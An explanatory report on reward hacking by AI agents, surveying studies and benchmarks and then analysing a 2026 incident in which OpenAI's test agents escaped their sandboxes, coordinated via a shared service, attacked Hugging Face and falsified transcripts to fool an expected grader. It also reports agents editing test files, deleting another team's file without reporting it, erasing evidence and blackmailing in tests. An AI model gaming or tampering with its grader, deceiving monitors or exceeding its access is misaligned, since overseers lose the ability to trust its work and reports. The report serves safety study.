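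According to the same post, small changes in wording could alter a model's behaviour considerably, and a single AI judge decided what counted as cheating. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any particular rate.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks that agents could cheat on in two ways. They could write code that returned the expected answers to the known tests without solving the problem, which is reward gaming, or they could edit the test files, which is tampering. The paper reports explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

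Gabor and colleagues also compared three ways of catching cheats: checking whether the test files had changed, running extra tests that the agent had never seen, and asking another language model to read the code. The language model was very good at judging the clear cases, and the extra tests added little. Checking the test files can only catch tampering, so it misses an agent that games the tests without changing the files.

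### What learning to cheat does to the model

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to get false scores by cheating on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave outside those tasks. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that a correct program would fail. They took this approach from *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that measures how readily models exploit tests. The environment had known holes, and the model's instructions included hints about them. Some holes let the model stop a test run before any test could fail, which is tampering. Others let it recognise the tests and return the answers they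 expected, which is gaming.

As a control, Jose and Stastny trained the same model on the same problems with the holes patched. They repeated each kind of training five times and then gave the models three sets of tests unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it was a trading assistant that could gain more influence by framing a human colleague. In the third, an automated auditor probed it in a range of invented conversations.

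The runs that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time after 24 training steps. Their misalignment scores rose as they learned to cheat, while scores in the other runs did not. So a well-protected grader can keep wrong rewards out of the training data, and it may also keep the model from becoming one that blackmails people.

Changing the training instructions also seems to prevent the wider misbehaviour, even with the grader left exposed. Jose and Stastny added a line saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. The Anthropic researchers had found the same in 2025. Their explanation, roughly, is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to think of itself as a rule-breaker.

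That remedy is less well established than the problem. Golechha and colleagues, who also tried to reproduce the Anthropic result, saw no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny's own attempt to give the permission in advance failed. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model said it agreed, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

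Even where permission works, it doesn't change the reward. The model still gets full marks for programs that don't solve the problem, so it learns to cheat instead of learning to program. A developer who wants a capable model would have to fix the grader anyway.

### Locking the grader

Atinafu and Cohen measured the effect of adding a lock. Their agents had to improve three small machine-learning programs. One predicted credit risk, one recognised objects in images, and one judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. Each run started in a fresh copy of the folder. The agent proposed edits, and a separate program applied them, trained the model, evaluated it and recorded which files the code had opened.

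The agent could cheat in two ways, by tampering with the evaluation script or by letting the training code read the test data. The second is gaming, because the grader works as built and correctly computes a score that means very little.

The researchers tried every combination of two defences, locking the grader and locking the test data. When the grader was locked, the agent could still edit the evaluation script in its folder, but the score came from a clean copy stored outside. When the data was locked, the training code got an error whenever it tried to open the test data. A scripted attacker tried both to edit the script and to read the test data in every run, while the researchers asked ordinary agents only to improve the score.

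| Defence | What the scripted attacker achieved | Ordinary agents' runs with a false score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tampering and reading the test data | 50% |
| Grader locked | Reading the test data | 0% |
| Data locked | Tampering | 50% |
| Both locked | Neither | 0% |

Each figure for ordinary agents comes from 240 runs with each of two language models. A control agent that made no edits never set off the cheating detectors in any of the four conditions.

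Locking the grader eliminated all the cheating by ordinary agents in this experiment. None of them tried to read the test data, although nothing stopped them in half of the runs. This is only partly reassuring, because the scripted attacker succeeded every time its route was open. An agent that found the grader locked and needed another way to raise its score could have used the test data.

The 50% figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would tamper. Both language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a version of Qwen with 7 billion, were small and old. A model like that might rewrite an evaluation script because it is confused about which file to edit, and Atinafu and Cohen count any such edit as an attempt. Half of the runs also used one agent design and half used another, so a rate of exactly 50% for both language models could mean that one design edited the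 script every time and the other never did.

The zero follows almost directly from how the lock works. When the grader is locked, the program discards the result from the agent's copy and uses the score from the clean copy, so no edit inside the folder can affect that. Atinafu and Cohen exclude attacks on the operating system, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could reach the clean copy. Amazon's engineers had that problem when their sandboxes accepted commands from anyone on the internal network.

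Locking the grader made the ordinary agents' runs about 25% to 31% longer. For the control agent, which made no edits, both locks together added only about 2%. Most of the extra time seems to come from scoring the work again each time the agent changes something. This is a substantial expense for a company that runs millions of sandboxes, but it is small compared with the cost of training a model on false scores.

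*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 much stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tasks took several steps and offered shortcuts that might occur in real work, such as skipping a check, guessing the answer from information near the task or tampering with functions that affect the evaluation. Simple changes to make the environment harder to exploit reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The models still completed as many tasks.

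These results suggest that locking the grader brings a large benefit for little effort, but a locked grader still has to run the agent's program, and a lock can't fix poor tests. An agent that returns memorised answers will pass a locked test as easily as an open one.

### Telling the model not to cheat

In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), strict instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs checked individually for cheating. With no warning, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, in which models were told which behaviours were forbidden and that cheating would mean automatic failure.

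That is a large improvement, but eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. Fewer models searched the web for published solutions, so a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the systems that ran the test. This shift is a concern for the reward path, because an instruction that forbids the easy cheats may leave mostly the ones aimed at the grading system.

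The failures may occur partly because models don't regard what they do as cheating. In 72% of the cheating runs in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the model wrote a justification, often presenting the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Asking models afterwards isn't reliable either. When UK AISI asked models about runs in which they had cheated, the models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

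Agents that work in groups can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When that record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

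After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

Locking the grader is like rejecting a cheat, because the agent can still try to tamper but earns no reward for it. Vaid's results suggest that this isn't enough if other agents can read about the attempt. Developers who run agents in teams should probably also remove rejected cheats from the shared record, or the next agent will look for a version that works.

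### Cheating rates in December 2026

The most recent comparison of models comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. The company had tested 20 models. The tracker's score for reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others from the tracker that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

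| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Four models with published weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%.

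Only part of this is reward tampering. By Faisal's description, the test counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating. The first is interfering with the program that scores the agent, which is tampering. The second is reaching the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, which is gaming. The third is crossing a boundary the agent was supposed to respect, which is gaming if the agent does so to copy an answer and tampering if it does so to change the grader.

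In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Any program that measured free space would have given an accurate reading. Locking the grader would not have prevented the damage, because the flaw was in what the task rewarded.

Each model's rate combines all three kinds, so it is an upper limit on how often that model tampered in these scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra tampered in at most 0.8% of its runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash might have tampered in most of its runs or in very few.

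The averages also come from only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models near the top. The likely range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the figure for Gemini 4 Neon, so the order of neighbouring models could easily change. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the small number of scenarios.

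Low cheating rates on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones, either. Models that hardly ever cheated on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*'s standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, which fits the earlier calculation for hopeless tasks.

### Are the temptations too artificial?

A sceptic could say that these experiments mostly show how models behave when researchers set them up to cheat. Anthropic's 2024 study rewarded dishonesty on purpose. Jose and Stastny gave their model tests that no correct program could pass and hinted at ways around them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in existing tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. All of these set-ups make it easier for a model to find a way to cheat, and sometimes cheating is the only way to succeed.

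This is a good objection to reading the rates as forecasts. A planted opening shows how often a model will use an opening that exists, whereas the rate in real work also depends on how many openings there are:

share of runs with cheating = share of runs with an opening × share of those in which the agent uses it

If one task in 20 had an exposed grader and a model exploited 10% of those graders, it would cheat in 0.5% of its runs. The rate would be 10% in an experiment where every task had an exposed grader.

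But researchers have also found cheating in tests that weren't designed to provoke it. NIST searched the logs of tests it had run for other reasons and found agents that had obtained solutions they weren't meant to see. People confirmed each successful case. According to Kouremetis, NIST found a cheating rate of only 0.3% in one set of cybersecurity exercises.

UK AISI found much more cheating in its own cybersecurity tests in 2026, although it hadn't prompted any model to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so UK AISI treats its figures as lower limits. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't their targets and probed the evaluation software for leaked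 answers. An agent that copies an answer from the evaluation software has come dangerously close to the grader, but this is still gaming because the agent hasn't changed the grader.

Reports from ordinary use suggest a similar balance. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so we can't use the reports to estimate how often agents misbehave. They do show that some users have run into the problem without looking for it.

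Tampering with the record of the work seems rarer still, but there is at least one example. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a 2026 METR study of agents inside AI companies, in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task. It used something else, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had got its result. A grader that relied on that evidence could not have detected the switch. METR's researchers didn't think the agents they studied were cause for alarm yet.

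There is less evidence from ordinary training, because companies publish little of it. The Amazon agent bypassed its tests with a configuration file even though nobody had set up the task to catch it cheating, but o3's training included very little successful reward hacking. Anthropic's 2025 experiment only partly resembled ordinary training. The coding tasks came from real training, but the researchers had given the model information about how to cheat on them.

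Training is also where a low rate is least comforting. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard task with an exposed grader, and the trainer samples eight attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent,

chance that at least one attempt cheats = 1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

At that rate, about 770 of 10,000 such tasks would include at least one cheat. If the other seven attempts at a task fail without cheating, training strongly reinforces the cheat.

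Staged experiments probably exaggerate how often a model will tamper on a given day, but they can understate what happens after a few thousand rounds of training on the same exposed grader. Jose and Stastny's model went from cheating occasionally to cheating almost every time in only 24 steps, though it was given hints. Before training starts, a developer can't do much about a model's willingness to cheat, but can check whether the model can write to the files that decide its score.

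## What were OpenAI's agents after when they left their sandboxes in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were supposed to be working on a hacking test. Most of those that joined the break-in seem to have been looking for information on how their grader worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

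On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and the article *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results.

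### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a particular security flaw, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI, none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks. The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of cases the intended flaw gives an attacker no way in. They hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance which flaws an attacker can use.

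OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July, some with enough budget to run for days. Each had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sandboxes shared one service, which agents used to install software. Stuck agents discovered they could leave notes there for others to read. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked there for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

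### The check the agents expected

It took the agents four hours to find a way to cheat on every task, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). ExploitGym generates its flags by a rule, which the agents worked out from public material. They could then game the reward by producing the right flag without breaking into anything.

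They didn't think it would be enough. Some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes two conditions for a pass. Their instructions also told them to use only the intended flaw and said that any other approach would fail. The agents concluded that an AI grader would read their transcripts to check how they had got the flag:

what the agents expected: pass = right flag and obtained through the intended flaw

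what OpenAI's grader checked: pass = right flag

OpenAI had never added the second check to its own version of the grader. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out, and OpenAI says that nothing the agents did afterwards improved their scores.

The agents' mistaken belief in this check was reasonable, given what they had read. It discouraged the simple cheat but gave them a reason to target the record that the imaginary grader would read. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag, because they expected the grader to find where the flag first appeared in the transcript and disqualify the agent.

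The missing check may also have affected earlier scores. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, or 269 to 359, are impossible, yet OpenAI's models had at some point got the right answer on all but 198. Either the estimate is too high, or some earlier passes came by a route other than the intended one, which a grader that checks only the flag would have accepted.

### Attempts on the test, the grader and the record

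Several of the agents' largest projects were attempts at reward tampering. In one, they tried to make their task easier by replacing the programs they had to break into with altered versions that they could actually break into using the intended flaw. They built many altered programs and stored copies where the test machines might fetch them, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

Agents also tried to find out how the grader worked. An agent can't normally watch its own grading, because the system shuts it down once it submits, so some agents left behind small programs that would report to the message board when grading began. Several of these went off by accident, and the agents responsible apologised to the others. But one program revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader.

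The agents got furthest with falsifying their transcripts. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, the command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it came back at once with "SPOOFTEST".

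No agent appears to have used this method to fake a whole solution. The method also couldn't help a poisoned agent, which needed to remove something already in its transcript. Some agents edited the logs they could find in their own sandboxes, though they correctly suspected that these weren't the logs that counted. METR found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript.

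OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries were in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and METR guesses that an AI grader would have read the same transcripts. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record. If they don't, the agents corrupted part of the reward path, although nothing depended on it in this test.

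### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents were looking for any records on Hugging Face of other attempts at ExploitGym or a similar test, which might show how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
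|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target program restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%.

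OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions and says that the agents wanted to cheat by finding them online. But OpenAI's article adds that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader. METR's explanation fits this better, since an agent that already has the flag has little reason to look for solutions.

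The two motives overlap. A worked solution that used the intended flaw would also have satisfied the imaginary check, and METR says it often couldn't tell which motive an agent had. Many agents had no clear plan and just hoped to find something useful. METR also didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail, so the table supports the claim that interest in the grader was widespread better than it supports the exact count of 97 agents.

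In the attack, the agents copied private data and code from Hugging Face but found little that helped them deceive the grader. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Giving up a score to help the group

Some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. To learn about the grader, for example, an agent had to submit its work, which ended its run, so it would never see the result. This behavior doesn't fit the assumption behind most arguments about reward tampering, which is that each agent wants reward for itself.

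This was a small sacrifice for a poisoned agent, because it already expected to fail. Others used that argument to recruit volunteers. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that "our own utility maybe already near zero" and agreed. But agents also shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents that only took from the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, which may explain some of this.

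These agents come closer than o3 did to meeting Turner's test for a system that aims directly at reward, because they tried to alter the grading itself. But the test also requires a system to choose reward over finishing its task. An agent can't make that choice when its task is impossible, so we don't know what these agents would have done if an honest solution had been available.

The agents' deception mainly targeted automatic checks. METR found very little reasoning about how to hide from people. The agents discussed their plans against the grader openly, apparently assuming the grader wouldn't read their reasoning. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent did so.

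### What earlier training had rewarded

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so passing it would not have changed the model. The agents tried to pass anyway, as Bengio and colleagues would expect of models that had learned in training to work for reward.

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded them for doing things they weren't allowed to do. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the testing interface to get the original and copied it into its submission. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained more control of the machine than it was supposed to have and used it to change the time. Both agents received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely.

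The message boards also began in training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. By the end of the month, agents were also using the shared service to reach the internet. OpenAI trained the main model involved in July's attack during this period. In one training run that contributed to that model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

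Better barriers in training could have prevented this, but OpenAI's had flaws, so some tricks earned reward. Both examples are gaming rather than tampering, so if training led to the attempts at tampering in July, the models must have generalised from one to the other, as the model in Anthropic's 2024 experiment did when it went from flattery to editing its reward.

OpenAI says only that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Its evidence is that the behaviour increased during training. It didn't train a second copy of the model with the holes closed, a comparison Jose and Stastny made with a much smaller model.

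### Broken tasks, training, monitoring and a shared service

The unsolved tasks explain a lot about which agents went looking for a way to cheat. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So out of every 100 tasks discussed, 93 came from the 198 unsolved ones and 7 from the other 700:

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other, which fits the earlier arithmetic about hopeless tasks. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. An agent could have given up on an impossible task instead of breaking into another company, but these models rarely gave up, which their training helps explain.

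Separate agents became a group through the shared service. Without it, each would have had to discover every trick alone, and the others would have learned nothing from experiments that ended an agent's run. Removing one service may not stop agents from communicating, though. After the agents' activity knocked the service out, OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which wiped the old message board. Within two days, agents were communicating through it again by a different method. METR also found some of them exchanging files through outside websites.

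Gaps in monitoring help explain why the agents could carry on for so long, though not why they tried to cheat. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

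OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors used in its review, so catching the same incident is an easy test for them.

OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. The sandbox's weaknesses and the broken tasks were therefore not enough by themselves to produce the attack. The instructions agents received about their limits also made a large difference.

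OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but the individual events were not, since agents had been setting up message boards for two months and a test in which a third of the tasks may be impossible will keep producing stuck agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The objection seems fair as applied to the word "outlier", though several of the causes were prosaic and OpenAI could fix them.

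### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, which ended on 13 July. The investigation didn't cover the earlier training or a later attack in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. METR therefore couldn't check OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model, and METR couldn't run experiments on that model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

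METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. It stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from what it notes in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. This may have made the agents look better intentioned or better organised than they were. The main facts are more reliable, because METR had the original messages and could trace almost all of a random sample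 of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them.

METR also didn't look closely at what the agents finally submitted. Some may have passed by submitting the flag they had worked out, without knowing that the check was missing. If so, the grader gave false scores even though nobody had tampered with it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It removed the shared software service from its research sandboxes, restricted their internet access and added separate layers of isolation. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. The delay was only partly due to the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

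In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and testing, and a trial in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. These were the same kinds of failure as in July, so the new barriers also needed repairs, though it is much better for OpenAI to find such flaws in a deliberate attack than in an ordinary test.

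OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported in November that the company now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

The change that bears most directly on reward is OpenAI's increasing use of graders that give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives a stuck agent an honest way to earn some reward. The amount of credit is hard to set. If reporting a task as broken earned 0.5 and solving it earned 1, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a task would do better to report it as broken. To avoid that, the grading has to take account of which tasks are actually broken, and nobody yet knows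 how many of the 198 are.

There is little public evidence so far of how well these changes work. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's December tests is encouraging, but Gray Swan has no score for the internal model behind the July attack, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from OpenAI's response.
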